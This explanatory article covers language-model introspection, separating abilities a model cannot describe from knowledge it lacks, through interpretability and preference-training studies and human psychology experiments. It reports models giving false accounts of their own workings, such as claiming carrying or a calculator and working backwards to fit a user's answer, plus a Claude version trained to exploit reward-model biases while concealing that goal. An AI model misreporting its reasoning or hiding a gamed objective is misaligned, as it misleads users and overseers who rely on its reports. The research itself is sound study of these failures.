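# Telling Knowledge a Model Cannot Express from Knowledge It Lacks

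## Knowing without being able to say, and answering without knowing

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how text continues. Users often ask a model whether it knows a fact, how it got a result, or why it picked one option over another. Its answers to such questions are self-reports, and they can go wrong in two ways. The model may do something well but describe it badly, or it may answer confidently when nothing inside it supports the answer. Both failures can produce the same words, but anyone relying on the model needs to know which one has happened, because a model can be good at a task and still explain it badly.

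A language model processes text as tokens (words or fragments of words) and generates one token at a time. For each new token, it runs the text so far through a stack of layers, and each layer transforms the numbers, called activations, that it receives from the layer below. The activations contain whatever the model has computed about the text. The last layer produces a probability for every possible next token, and a sampling rule picks one. At temperature 0 the rule picks the most likely token, while at temperature 1 it picks at random in proportion to the probabilities, so the same model can give different answers to the same question. Pretraining adjusts the network until it predicts ordinary text well, which produces a base model. Fine-tuning adjusts it further on a smaller set of chosen material, which is how developers make an assistant that answers questions and sometimes responds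 that it doesn't know.

### A right sum and a wrong account of it

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from the AI company Anthropic, adds 36 and 59. Their method builds a more readable stand-in for the network from "features", components that each tend to switch on for one recognisable thing, and then maps how the features influence each other. They found that the model ran two computations in parallel. One estimated the sum by adding something near 36 to something near 60 to get something near 92. The other worked out only the last digit, since a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together, the two results gave 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

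The researchers then asked the model for the sum in conversation. It answered 95, and when they asked how it had got that answer, it said it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens, which is the method children learn at school. But when they traced how the model produced the 95 in that same conversation, they found the same features as before.

The last-digit feature is no fluke of one prompt. It also switches on in tables of astronomical measurements and in journal citations, where the volume number added to the year before the journal's founding gives the year of publication. In one citation that should end in 1995, the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 plus 9, and the model predicted 1998. So there is an internal regularity that tracks the thing in question and can drive the model's answers, which is what "pattern" means from here on. When a pattern guides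 behaviour and the model cannot describe it correctly under the ways of asking that someone has tried, the model has an inexpressible competence. (One brief question is thin support for "cannot". The addition case is the standard illustration, and even there nobody should treat the matter as closed.)

It is unclear how far the example generalises. Lindsey and colleagues get satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they present their cases as proof that a mechanism exists somewhere, without claiming to know how common it is. Other models do add in ways not taught in school. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized models represent numbers along a helix and appear to add by manipulating the helices.

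In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) could read carry values from the activations of the open model Olmo-3-7B-Instruct. But swapping activations between problems with opposite carries changed the answer in the way a different carry should in at most 12.5% of 64 test pairs. When the model wrote out its working, cutting off its access to the carry steps disturbed what followed more than cutting off random steps did. The claim "I carried the 1" may therefore be accurate when a model has just written the carry down but false when it answered in a single word.

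### A fluent answer with nothing behind it

Lindsey and colleagues showed the opposite failure by giving Claude 3.5 Haiku the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" without the usual chat formatting, so that it behaved like a base model. It continued with pickleball and described the game, though it had no information about any Michael Batkin. Sentences that start this way end with the name of a sport, so a model trained to predict text supplies one. In a chat, the same model wrote that it could find no record of such a person.

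Fine-tuning does not always stop a model from answering without knowing. When the researchers asked in a chat for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper he did not write. The trace suggests that, in a chat, features that amount to "can't answer" are on by default, and features for familiar names and topics suppress them. Karpathy's name seems to have been familiar enough to partly suppress them, even though the model did not know the answer. When the researchers weakened the familiarity features enough, the model declined to answer.

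This is absent competence, meaning that the model has no pattern for the matter in question, whatever it outputs. The matter has to be stated exactly, because the model did represent Karpathy's name as familiar and connected with deep learning. It apparently lacked the list of his papers, but one wrong title is weak evidence of that, since another wording of the question might have elicited a right one.

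Explanations can be empty in the same way. Asked for the cosine of 23,423, which it cannot compute directly, the model wrote that it had used a calculator. It had no calculator, and the trace showed no sign of a calculation, though the researchers allow that their method could have missed one. When the user suggested an answer, the model worked backwards from it to find intermediate steps that would lead there. On an easier problem, the square root of 0.64, the written steps matched the trace, which showed the model using the square root of 64 as an intermediate step. The model's accounts of using a calculator for the cosine and carrying for the sum are both false and both sound like ordinary arithmetic, so it is hard to tell from them that the model had a working method for the sum but guessed the cosine.

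### Why one answer cannot settle it

These cases fill a grid with the pattern on one side and the report on the other.

| | Report right | Report wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Pattern present** | Finds the root of 0.64 through the root of 64, and writes that | Adds 36 and 59 by two parallel paths, and reports carrying |
| **Pattern absent** | Has no information about Michael Batkin, and writes that it has none | Cannot compute the cosine of 23,423, and reports using a calculator |

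An investigator can't place a model in the grid from a single answer, because that requires knowing both what the model knows and whether its report matches. "I have no reliable information about that" is correct in the Batkin case but would be wrong about a fact the model holds. Lindsey (2026) points out in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* that models both claim knowledge they lack and disclaim knowledge they have. A confident tone doesn't help the investigator either. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) surveys findings that models invent facts with high certainty, across many models and tasks.

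A correct report is not safe evidence either. A model may accurately describe itself as a transformer, the standard design for language models, only because it learned that sentence in training. Lindsey therefore requires grounding as well as accuracy, meaning that the report must depend causally on the state it describes, so that a different state would have produced a different report. Researchers usually call an explanation faithful when it reflects the process that produced the answer. That definition combines two properties that need separate tests: whether a model's reports about its behaviour match that behaviour, and whether they depend causally on the process inside. From here on, "faithfulness" refers only to the first property and "grounding" refers to the second.

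*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) shows that a model's report about its internal states can be right without being grounded in them. In an earlier experiment, models learned to predict labels that researchers had computed from the models' own activations, and the researchers took this as a sign of introspection. Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the input text alone, and these matched or outperformed the models. When they broke the link between the labels and the meaning of the text, the models' accuracy fell nearly to that of always guessing the more common label, so all the earlier successes could have come from the input text alone.

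### When the model could tell and does not

The cell for a present pattern and a wrong report may also include models that are reluctant to reveal the pattern. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a version of Claude that Marks and colleagues trained to exploit the known biases of reward models, the automatic graders that developers use in fine-tuning. They also penalised it for mentioning those biases. The resulting model had a goal that it was reluctant to reveal when asked directly.

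The goal was certainly present in the model. Lindsey and colleagues found a feature for the graders' biases that was active in all 100 short chat prompts they tried, but in only one of the same 100 texts without chat formatting. One bias favoured poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. When the researchers suppressed the bias features in one such example, the probability of the extra verse fell from about 48% to about 12%.

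Here the model could describe or use the pattern but does not, because of its training, instructions or incentives. This does not require a secret goal. Lindsey found that some older Claude models were reluctant to take part in exercises about their internal states, and that versions trained against refusing did better. A tester who had seen only the reluctant versions might have concluded that the models lacked the ability. Changing the incentives can lead a model to give a report it was withholding, but it does not help a model that has no correct description to give.

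### Why a network can hold what it cannot describe

The simplest explanation for why a language model fails to describe its own workings is that learning to do a thing and learning to explain it are separate processes. Lindsey and colleagues suggest this for the sum. Training shaped the addition circuits directly, because they produced right answers. The model learned its explanation by imitating explanations in the training text, and people who explain a sum talk about carrying. Ordinary training to predict text never checks the explanation against the circuits. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) starts from this gap between plausible explanations and the computations behind the answers, and asks whether training aimed at a model's own internals could close it.

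A pattern may also sit where the circuits that compose a reply cannot use it. Activations pass from earlier layers to later ones, and these circuits can work only with what reaches them in a usable form. Lindsey and colleagues saw something close to this when a trick prompt had Claude 3.5 Haiku join the initials of four words. The model wrote "BOMB", but the computations for the separate letters fed directly into the output without being combined into an internal representation of the word. The circuits that recognise dangerous requests therefore had nothing to detect until the model had written it. Location also matters in more direct tests. When Lindsey inserted a concept into models' activations at the right layer and strength, the best models could name it about 20% of the time.

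Some patterns may have no short description. A network can weigh many small cues without computing anything that corresponds to a rule. Human taste in writing may work this way. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) could predict it better with models that learned from examples than with any written criteria they found.

### The same gap in people

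Philosophers and psychologists encountered this problem long before language models existed. Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, starts from "things that we know but cannot tell". A cyclist can stay upright without being able to say how, and may have an entirely wrong idea of how it is done. People can recognise a face among millions without being able to list the features that set it apart. Polanyi also cites experiments in which certain nonsense syllables came with an electric shock. Subjects began to anticipate the shock when those syllables appeared, but picked out the wrong syllables when questioned.

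Other people may be able to describe tacit knowledge, in this sense, even when the person who has it cannot. Polanyi grants that studying the cyclist's movements might reveal how the balancing works, but the cyclist could already balance without being able to say how. Circuit tracing is roughly that kind of study applied to the model's addition. Polanyi's explanation of tacit knowledge fits the model less well. He argues that we rely on the parts of a skill while attending to the whole, and that attending to the parts spoils the performance. Nothing in the addition circuit obviously corresponds to that.

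Polanyi's cyclist may have no answer, but the people studied in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) gave wrong ones. The two psychologists asked 52 passersby to choose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. People preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one, but nobody gave position as a reason, and virtually everyone denied its influence when asked directly. Nisbett and Wilson also describe an older experiment by Norman Maier, whose subjects had to find a way to bring together two hanging cords. Maier would casually set one cord swinging as a hint, and subjects typically found the solution within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third of them mentioned the hint. Some had also seen a decoy hint that helped no one, and all of those subjects credited the decoy.

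Nisbett and Wilson conclude that people explain their responses by judging what would plausibly cause them. In one of their supporting studies, students read a passage from a John Updike novel, with or without a description of a baby's messy crib. The description had no measurable effect on the passage's emotional impact, yet 86% of those who read it said it had increased the impact. Students who read the version without it predicted nearly the same effect, so those reporting on their own experience did no better than those guessing from outside. On this view, even a correct report is a plausible theory that happens to be true, and a language model trained on an enormous number of such theories is well equipped to produce them.

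There are limits to what these findings show. Nisbett and Wilson admit that they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical reply, objects that the stocking study tests knowledge of what caused a decision, while introspection can only be about the deciding itself. This objection narrows what the study can show about introspection, but the explanations people gave were still false. Stronger counterevidence comes from five studies by Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025). *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* reports that they had people choose between options with several attributes, like those that matter in renting a home, and compared people's accounts with the strategy that their choices revealed. Accuracy varied a good deal, but it was often high, and higher than a sample of decision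 scientists had predicted. Perhaps this is because people deliberately weigh rent against location but don't deliberately choose stockings by their place on the table. If so, the reliability of a self-report depends on the process it describes, and a model's false account of how it did a sum is little evidence about the accuracy of its other accounts.

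## Stating the claim and choosing the controls

If the reliability of a self-report depends on the process it describes, each claim about what a model knows needs its own test. Before running the test, the tester should write down exactly which pattern the model has if the claim is true, what behaviour that pattern should produce, and what report would count as a correct description of the pattern. The tester should also list rival explanations for the likely results. Someone who decides these things only after seeing the answers can nearly always find a pattern that fits the behaviour and a phrase in the model's reply that fits the pattern.

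### From "understands chess openings" to something testable

"The model understands chess openings" could mean that it can name them or that it plays them well, and a model might do one without the other. A narrower claim is that the model picks its move from the position on the board, regardless of the order of earlier moves. The Queen's Gambit Declined, a standard opening, often begins 1.d4 d5 2.c4 e6 3.Nc3 Nf6. The much rarer sequence 1.Nc3 Nf6 2.d4 d5 3.c4 e6 reaches the same position. If the claim is true, the model should choose any given fourth move for White as often after one sequence as after the other.

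A tester could sample a hundred fourth moves after each sequence, and do the same for many other pairs of sequences. Some difference will appear by chance, and comparing two batches of a hundred from the same sequence gives a rough estimate of how much. For the report, the tester could ask the model whether its fourth move would change if the same position had come about in a different order. The answer is correct if it matches whether the model's choices actually change.

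Even a perfect result has other possible explanations. The model might be guessing among sensible moves, and pick the same one after each sequence because the position offers only two or three. It might be using a surface shortcut, such as continuing a familiar sequence from memory, which is why one of the sequences has to be rare. The model's report could be correct because of general knowledge, since chess books explain that different move orders can lead to the same position. A model could repeat that while playing differently after each order.

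A wrong report can also have innocent explanations. The model may misunderstand the question and argue that its move was good, when the tester wanted to know what the choice depended on. Or it may be withholding the answer, perhaps because it is in a tutoring app whose instructions forbid it to discuss how it picks moves.

### Sorting strings without stating the rules

Psychologists have argued about these choices since 1967, when Arthur Reber coined the term "implicit learning" for experiments with artificial grammars. Such a grammar is a diagram of points joined by arrows, with a letter on each arrow. A string is grammatical if its letters can be read in order along a path from the start to an exit. In one grammar that many later studies used, MTTVRX is grammatical, but MVRTR is not, because no path puts T directly after R.

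*Characteristics of dissociable human learning systems* (Shanks and St. John, 1994) describes Reber's original experiment. People memorised strings from a grammar, then sorted new strings by whether they fitted its rules. They sorted 79% of 44 strings correctly but could not report the rules. Reber concluded that they had worked out the rules unconsciously. If he was right, their knowledge of the rules was an inexpressible competence, and the experiment would be a model for finding one.

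Shanks and St. John doubted claims that people are unaware of what they have learned, and they set two requirements for a study to support such a claim. Under the Information Criterion, the researcher must ask for the information that drives performance. Under the Sensitivity Criterion, the verbal test must be able to detect all the relevant knowledge, or at least as much of it as the performance test does. The practical way to meet the second criterion is to make the two tests as alike as possible, with the same cues and only the instructions different.

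They use an experiment by Pawel Lewicki and colleagues to show how a study can miss both. A target appeared in one of four quadrants of a screen, and in each set of seven trials, its positions on trials 1, 3, 4 and 6 determined its position on trial 7. Over thousands of sets, people got faster at finding the target on trial 7, and they slowed down when the researchers changed the rules. Nobody came close to stating a rule. But the researchers accepted a report only if it gave all four earlier positions together with the final one, and the position on trial 6 alone made two quadrants twice as likely as the others on trial 7. Someone who had learned only that pattern would have sped up, but would have failed the verbal test even if they described the pattern perfectly.

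Sensitivity was also a problem. People pressed the keys with the display in front of them but had to describe the sequences from memory. They may also have assumed that the researchers wanted complete rules, and so not reported partial knowledge.

### When the knowledge is in fragments

Reber's result is open to the same objection, because people can sort strings fairly well without any rules. Perruchet and Pacteau (1990), in *Synthetic Grammar Learning*, gave some people whole strings to study and others only the pairs of letters that the strings contained, such as VX and TT. Nobody can learn the routes through a grammar from loose pairs. Yet the people who had studied pairs got 61.0% of the new strings right, against 59.3% for those who had studied whole strings. (These figures leave out strings that began with a forbidden letter, which people who had seen only pairs had no way to judge.)

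In another experiment, everyone studied whole strings. Some of the ungrammatical test strings contained a forbidden pair, and the others had a permitted pair in the wrong place. Perruchet and Pacteau scored people on the percentage of ungrammatical strings they rejected minus the percentage of grammatical strings they rejected, so that random answers would score zero. People scored about 20 on the forbidden pairs but only 7 on the misplaced ones.

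People also recognised the pairs. A further group rated how sure they were of having seen each of the 25 possible pairs. Perruchet and Pacteau used these ratings to simulate someone who rejects any string containing an unfamiliar pair. On a standard test, the simulation scored 18.9, compared with 17.2 for real people. So people sorted the strings mostly using knowledge they could show when asked about pairs. Asking them for rules instead had failed the Information Criterion and largely created the apparent gap between what they knew and what they could tell.

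*Implicit and Explicit Knowledge Bases in Artificial Grammar Learning* (Dienes, Broadbent and Berry, 1991) compares two tests of the knowledge that the same people could express. After sorting 65% of strings correctly, people described how they had decided, but the rules they stated would have sorted only 55% correctly. The researchers then showed them the beginnings of strings and asked which letters could come next. A simulation based on those answers sorted 63% correctly. The free descriptions were the less sensitive test, and a tester who used only them would have reported a large body of knowledge that people could not express.

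Knowledge of fragments doesn't explain all the results. The score of 7 on misplaced pairs was low but reliably above that of people who had studied random strings. Shanks and St. John also discuss an experiment in which people who had studied letter strings could sort sequences of musical tones built on the same grammar, though the gain was only about 5%. Knowing letter pairs doesn't help with tones, so these people had apparently learned something more abstract. Shanks and St. John suspect it was simple enough that they could have reported it if asked.

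They also concede that a test of awareness may pick up unconscious knowledge, because a person might choose the right next letter without knowing why. The problem is worse with language models, which are trained to continue strings. A correct continuation shows that the model is using the pattern, but it hardly counts as a report of the pattern. If a tester keeps making the questions more like the task until the model succeeds, the test may end up measuring performance on the task again.

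### The same design with language models

Ma and Xu (2025), in *Implicit In-Context Learning*, repeated three artificial-language experiments on OpenAI's general-purpose model gpt-4o and on o3-mini, which OpenAI trained for explicit reasoning. In the experiment on plurals, the models read short stories containing nine invented nouns. Some of the nouns took the regular plural ending "-ka", and the others each had a different ending. The models then filled in plurals for new nouns and answered two open questions about how they had decided and what patterns they had noticed.

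| | Used "-ka" for new nouns | Runs that named "-ka" as the regular ending |
|---|---|---|
| **o3-mini, five regular nouns** | 75.6% | 10 of 15 |
| **o3-mini, three regular nouns** | 56.7% | 7 of 15 |
| **gpt-4o, five regular nouns** | 41.7% | 0 of 15 |
| **gpt-4o, three regular nouns** | 5.0% | 0 of 15 |

In the third row, gpt-4o often used "-ka" but never named it. It still used "-ka" much less than the stories had, where the ending appeared on about three quarters of the plurals, and some of its runs called both "-ka" and "-po" regular. So although this looks like a gap between knowing and telling, something other than the pattern Ma and Xu were asking about may have guided the answers. In the last row, there was hardly any competence to report.

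Another experiment used sentences made of two phrases, each with a marker word followed by a content word. Each marker went only with certain content words, so "alt deech" was a permitted phrase and "alt hift" was not. After reading 24 correct sentences, gpt-4o accepted about 60% of the correct test sentences and none of the incorrect ones, including those with mismatched words. Yet it consistently failed to state which markers went with which words. It could have sorted the sentences by rejecting unfamiliar pairs of words, as people did with letters, and a question about general patterns might not reveal that. However, it also failed to repair the mismatched sentences, which it should have been able to do if it remembered the familiar pairs. Of the three experiments, this one provides the best candidate for competence that the model cannot express, but it needs a follow-up in which the tester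 asks directly about pairs.

o3-mini rejected nearly all of the same sentences. In many runs, its explanation was that it had accepted only sentences matching the examples, which agrees with what it did. When Ma and Xu asked it to correct faulty sentences, it succeeded almost every time by referring to the examples. The sorting test was the insensitive one in this case, and relying on it alone would have underestimated what the model could do.

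The last experiment copied one from *Comparing feedforward and recurrent neural network architectures with human behavior* (Alamia, Gauducheau and colleagues, 2020). In the original, fifteen people per grammar judged 480 strings, with feedback after each. On the two grammars that Ma and Xu reused, they learned to sort strings better than chance, but none could state any of the rules. They did better on seven multiple-choice questions about fragments, such as which letters tend to come first or to follow X, and showed more knowledge of the easier grammar. They also rated their confidence, a separate test of implicit knowledge. When Alamia and colleagues gave them a printed diagram of the rules, their accuracy rose, so they had probably not been using the full rules before.

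Both models also improved with practice, and they too answered the seven questions better for the easier grammar. The questions suit the Information Criterion because they are about fragments. But Ma and Xu gave the models no options to choose from, so the models' scores are not directly comparable with the people's. The models also still had the strings and feedback in the conversation when they answered, whereas people had to rely on memory. A model could have answered by looking back through the strings, which would show that it can analyse text, but not whether it has access to whatever guided its earlier judgments. One check would be to give the same conversation to a different model and see whether it answers just as well.

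### Which controls a test needs

The baseline also needs a control. An earlier study had found that people who had never seen a grammatical string could still sort more than half of the strings correctly, so Perruchet and Pacteau had some people study random strings. Some strings look more regular than others. A score of 55% therefore means little until the tester knows what people or models score without the relevant experience.

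The behavioural test and the verbal test can each give a false positive or a false negative, so a study needs at least four controls. For the chess claim, they might be as follows.

| Control | Case to test | Result to look for |
|---|---|---|
| **Positive, behaviour** | A chess program that calculates from the position alone | The same fourth move after both orders |
| **Negative, behaviour** | A program that copies the commonest continuation of the exact sequence from a database | A different move, or none, after the rare order |
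| **Positive, report** | The model, with an instruction to ignore move order that it demonstrably follows | An answer that the order makes no difference |
| **Negative, report** | A copy of the model that the tester has trained to vary its fourth move with the order | An answer that the order matters, or that it doesn't know |

If the copy in the last row still answers that order makes no difference, the original model's matching answer isn't evidence of self-knowledge, because that answer probably comes from chess books.

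The positive control for the report is the hardest to get right. Putting the rule in the prompt will show whether the question is confusing, the scoring is unfair or the model refuses to answer. But the model can copy the rule from the prompt, so success doesn't show that the question would elicit a rule it had learned from examples. To check that, the tester needs a pattern that the model learned in training and has already described in another setting. One existing source is a test model whose makers chose its hidden preferences.

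Without such a control, a tester can conclude very little from a failure to report. Paul Reber (2013), not Arthur Reber, traces much of the controversy over implicit memory to researchers defining it by an absence, such as the absence of awareness, when nobody can prove a negative. A positive control shows how often the test misses knowledge that is there, though it doesn't remove that difficulty. Suppose a model describes a known pattern correctly in only one run out of five. Even if it could describe the new pattern equally well, it would fail five times in a row about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33) and fifteen times in a row about 4% of the time.

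That calculation assumes independent runs. Ma and Xu ran gpt-4o at temperature 0, five times on each of three orderings of the stories, so some of its 15 failures to name "-ka" may be close to repeats. The success of o3-mini shows that the questions can elicit the right answer from some model, but not from gpt-4o. A direct check would be to give gpt-4o stories in which every noun takes "-ka" and ask the same two questions. If it still didn't name the ending, the original score of zero would be better evidence about the questions than about what gpt-4o had learned.

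## A test model whose hidden preferences are known

The plural experiment lacked a control in which gpt-4o had learned a pattern from examples and could demonstrably describe it. Researchers can build such a case by choosing a pattern, teaching it to a model only through examples, and then asking the model what it learned. Plunkett, Morris and colleagues (2025) did this in *Self-Interpretability* by training gpt-4o and the smaller gpt-4o-mini to choose goods and services for 100 fictitious characters, such as a condo for Macbeth. They set each character's tastes at random, so they knew the right answers and the models could not have read them anywhere.

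### One character, two hotels

Each character chooses between two things of the same kind, which differ in five attributes. The researchers draw a weight between −100 and 100 for each attribute. A positive weight means that the character wants more of it, and a weight near zero means that the character hardly cares. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, extended the method to models whose internals they could inspect. They also rescale each character's weights so that the largest is 100 or −100. The character's utility for an option x is a weighted sum over the five attributes:

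U(x) = Σ pᵢ × (xᵢ − minᵢ) / (maxᵢ − minᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the weight on attribute i, xᵢ is the option's value for that attribute, and minᵢ and maxᵢ are the lowest and highest values the researchers allow for it. The fraction converts miles, stars and decibels into numbers between 0 and 1, which makes the weights comparable.

One of their prompts offers Prometheus two hotels. The hotel details in this table come from that prompt, but the ranges and weights are only illustrative.

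| Attribute | Range | Weight | Hotel A | Hotel B | Effect on B's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Distance to centre (miles)** | 0–10 | 100 | 2.8 | 4.9 | +21.0 |
| **Room size (square feet)** | 200–800 | −40 | 458 | 428 | +2.0 |
| **Guest rating (stars)** | 2–5 | 25 | 4.0 | 3.1 | −7.5 |
| **Noise (decibels)** | 30–80 | 70 | 37 | 46 | +12.6 |
| **Age (years)** | 0–50 | −50 | 0 | 2 | −2.0 |

For distance, B's lead is 100 × (4.9 − 2.8) / 10 = 21. Adding up the column puts B ahead by 26.1, so the training example shows the two hotels followed by the answer "B". Almost any real traveller would choose A, which is closer, larger, better rated, quieter and newer. The weights are drawn at random so that a model can't work out this Prometheus's preferences from what it has read about hotels or about Prometheus.

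The researchers then fine-tune the model on many such choices. Each example contains two options and a letter, and the weights never appear.

### Three sets of weights

Training may not work perfectly, so the researchers next measure which weights the model actually uses. They give it new pairs of options and fit a logistic regression, which looks for five coefficients b₁ to b₅ that best predict its choices:

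probability of choosing A = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₁d₁ + … + b₅d₅))

Each dᵢ is A's value minus B's, divided by the attribute's range, so for the distance to the two hotels it is −0.21. Atkinson and colleagues fit the probabilities that the model gives to "A" and "B", because a 98% preference for A reveals more than a 52% preference. They use 16 choices for each character and rescale the coefficients in the same way as the original weights.

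In a separate conversation, the model again gets two options, but now must rate how heavily it weighted each attribute "while making your decision", from −100 to 100. It has made no decision in that conversation, so it can't infer its weights from an earlier answer. A correct report therefore shows knowledge of a lasting preference and needn't involve observing any particular decision. Atkinson and colleagues average 24 of these reports per character.

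The experiment now has three sets of weights: those the researchers drew, those the model uses and those it reports. Atkinson and colleagues define decision performance as the correlation between the weights the researchers drew and those the model uses. Faithfulness is the correlation between the weights the model uses and those it reports, whether or not it learned the intended ones. A correlation of 1 means that the two sets rise and fall in exact proportion, 0 means no linear relation, and −1 means exact reversal.

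Suppose a model uses the weights in the table but reports a typical traveller's tastes, with −80 for distance, 50 for room size, 90 for rating, −60 for noise and −30 for age. Its faithfulness for Prometheus would be −0.51. If it reported the right weights but halved them all, it would still score 1, because correlation doesn't depend on scale. A score for a single character means little, because two unrelated sets of five weights will correlate at 0.5 or more, positively or negatively, about 40% of the time. Averaging over many characters removes most of this chance variation.

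Both of OpenAI's models learned the characters' tastes well. Singh and colleagues report that the weights the models used correlated with the drawn weights at 0.84 for gpt-4o and 0.87 for gpt-4o-mini. The models' reports correlated with the weights they used at 0.54 and 0.50, although the training contained no reports. As a negative control, the researchers asked the original models, before this training, for the same weights, and the answers were almost uncorrelated with those weights (0.10 and −0.01). So the trained models had learned something about their own preferences that general knowledge couldn't supply, though an outsider who can sample the models' choices can also estimate the weights, as the researchers did.

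The characters also make withheld competence less likely. Developers often train models to deny having preferences, but a model can answer a question about Macbeth's taste in condos without contradicting that training. In later experiments, Plunkett and colleagues found similar results when they dropped the characters and told the models to choose for themselves.

### Good choices long before good reports

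Atkinson and colleagues trained Qwen3, a family of open models, on 100 characters. They left the original network unchanged and trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights that adjusts each layer's output. Models of all five sizes, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, reached a decision performance of about 0.9. Only the largest then began to report the new preferences.

The researchers tuned that model's training and saved copies, called checkpoints, along the way. Between checkpoints 1000 and 3000, its decision performance rose from 0.82 to 0.92, while its faithfulness rose from roughly 0.25 to 0.83. During that period, the model saw more choices but no examples of reports.

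Checkpoint 1000 is close to a textbook case of inexpressible competence. The researchers know which pattern the model should have learned, and its choices show that it learned that pattern, but its reports are mostly wrong. Checkpoint 3000 is a positive control. After more training, the model answers the same question well, so the question's wording can't explain the wrong reports at checkpoint 1000.

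Even the 0.25 may overstate what the earlier checkpoint could report about its training. All but the smallest Qwen3 model had some faithfulness before any fine-tuning, probably because common sense shaped both their choices and their reports. With a decision performance of 0.82, common sense may still have influenced the checkpoint's choices. If it also influenced the reports, the two would agree a little even if the checkpoint knew nothing about the new weights.

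The model gave all these reports immediately, without reasoning in writing first. When the researchers let the same checkpoints reason first, faithfulness stayed comparatively high throughout training, without the early collapse. This was a single run, and we can't tell from it how the reasoning helped. The model might have imagined some choices and inferred its weights from them, or writing might have given it better access to what it had stored. In either case, checkpoint 1000's competence is inexpressible only when the model must answer immediately, and a tester who tried only that mode would be wrong to conclude that the model can't describe its preferences.

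It is also unclear how often training produces good reports. The researchers chose the 32-billion-parameter run from 15 random settings by its average of decision performance and faithfulness, and so partly for reporting well. They also tried 15 settings on Google's Gemma-4 models. Some runs of the 31-billion-parameter version scored at least 0.9 on decision performance and at least 0.8 on faithfulness, while the others that chose well scored 0.3 or less on faithfulness. In every Gemma run, either both scores rose together or faithfulness stayed low, so none showed the delay seen in Qwen3. The delay may therefore be specific to Qwen3 or to this way of training it, but the gap between choosing and reporting appears in both families.

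The results for the Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters are harder to explain. These models chose well, but their faithfulness was noticeably negative. Because the weights were random, faithfulness should have averaged about zero if the reports were unrelated to them. The training must have somehow pushed the reports in the wrong direction. Atkinson and colleagues offer only a speculative explanation, which depends on where in the network the preferences are.

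### Preferences in the wrong layers

To locate the preferences, Atkinson and colleagues used ablation, removing the adapter's contribution from all of the model's 64 layers before a chosen point, or from all those after it. They repeated this with different points throughout the network, each time measuring how well the choices and reports still matched the drawn weights. If removing part of the adapter eliminates the match, that part probably carries the preferences.

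Checkpoint 3000 responded to these removals 5 or 6 layers earlier than checkpoint 1000 did. The researchers suspect that the model can report its preferences once they appear early enough for the circuits it already has for describing things to use them. A preference that enters at layer 50 can still affect the choice between "A" and "B", but a circuit at layer 40 that would help describe the preference can't use it. One of the Gemma models that reported well also had its preferences in earlier layers.

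This comparison is only suggestive, because checkpoint 3000 had trained three times as long, and longer training might have moved the preferences and improved the reports independently. To test whether the location of the preferences affects the reports, the researchers forced the preferences into particular layers. They used the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, which has 40 layers and could not report faithfully when they trained all of them. This time they trained adapters on only the first 5, 10, 15, 20, 25, 30 or 35 layers.

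With 10 or more trainable layers, the model still learned to choose well, with a decision performance of at least 0.75. Training only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers made its reports markedly more faithful than training later layers too. At least in this model, the improvement depended on which layers were trained, and not only on the smaller adapter that comes with training fewer layers. When the researchers froze the early layers and trained only the later ones, faithfulness was around zero or negative in every case.

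This is stronger evidence than the ablations, because the researchers controlled where the model could learn. It also suggests why the smaller models' reports were reversed. Perhaps training creates one representation of the preferences in early layers that supports good reports and another in later layers that distorts the reports, and the smaller models have only the later one. Nobody has shown why the later representation would reverse the reports, or why training moved the preferences earlier in the large Qwen3 model.

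### Whether the choice and the report share a mechanism

A faithful report can still lack grounding. Training on Prometheus's choices might give the model both a working preference for distant hotels and a separate stored fact that Prometheus likes distant hotels, and the report might come from the stored fact. Plunkett and colleagues call this "cached self-knowledge" and say their results can't rule it out. Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, extend the worry to any experiment that changes a model's internal state to see whether its report changes, because the intervention may affect the report by a path that bypasses that state.

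Very small changes to a model can alter both its behaviour and its self-description. In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) used the simplest possible adapter, on a single layer, to train a model to make risky economic choices. The model then described itself as risk-seeking in all its test answers, and adding one fixed vector to its activations had the same effect. A general push towards risk could make the model choose a gamble and also make it more likely to answer "risk" when asked whether it prefers risk or safety. It is harder to see how one such push could produce five different weights for each of 100 characters. Random weights are therefore a more demanding test, but they don't rule out the possibility that the model stores a separate description of its preferences.

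Atkinson and colleagues looked for grounding by checking whether the choices and reports used the same parts of the network. They froze checkpoints 1000 and 3000 and trained an even smaller adapter on top of each, using the same choices by one new character. They repeated this for many characters and kept the 32 pairs in which both adapters chose well (a decision performance of at least 0.9) but faithfulness was below 0.3 for the one on checkpoint 1000 and above 0.9 for the one on checkpoint 3000.

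For each small adapter, they estimated how much each component contributed to the model's output as they turned the adapter up from off to fully on. They did this once with prompts asking for a choice and once with prompts asking for a report. The result was two long lists of scores, c for choices and r for reports. The attribution similarity is the cosine of the angle between them:

attribution similarity = (c · r) / (|c| |r|)

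It equals 1 if both tasks rely on the same components in the same proportions, and is near 0 if the two lists have little in common. Computing it doesn't require reading the report or knowing whether the report is true.

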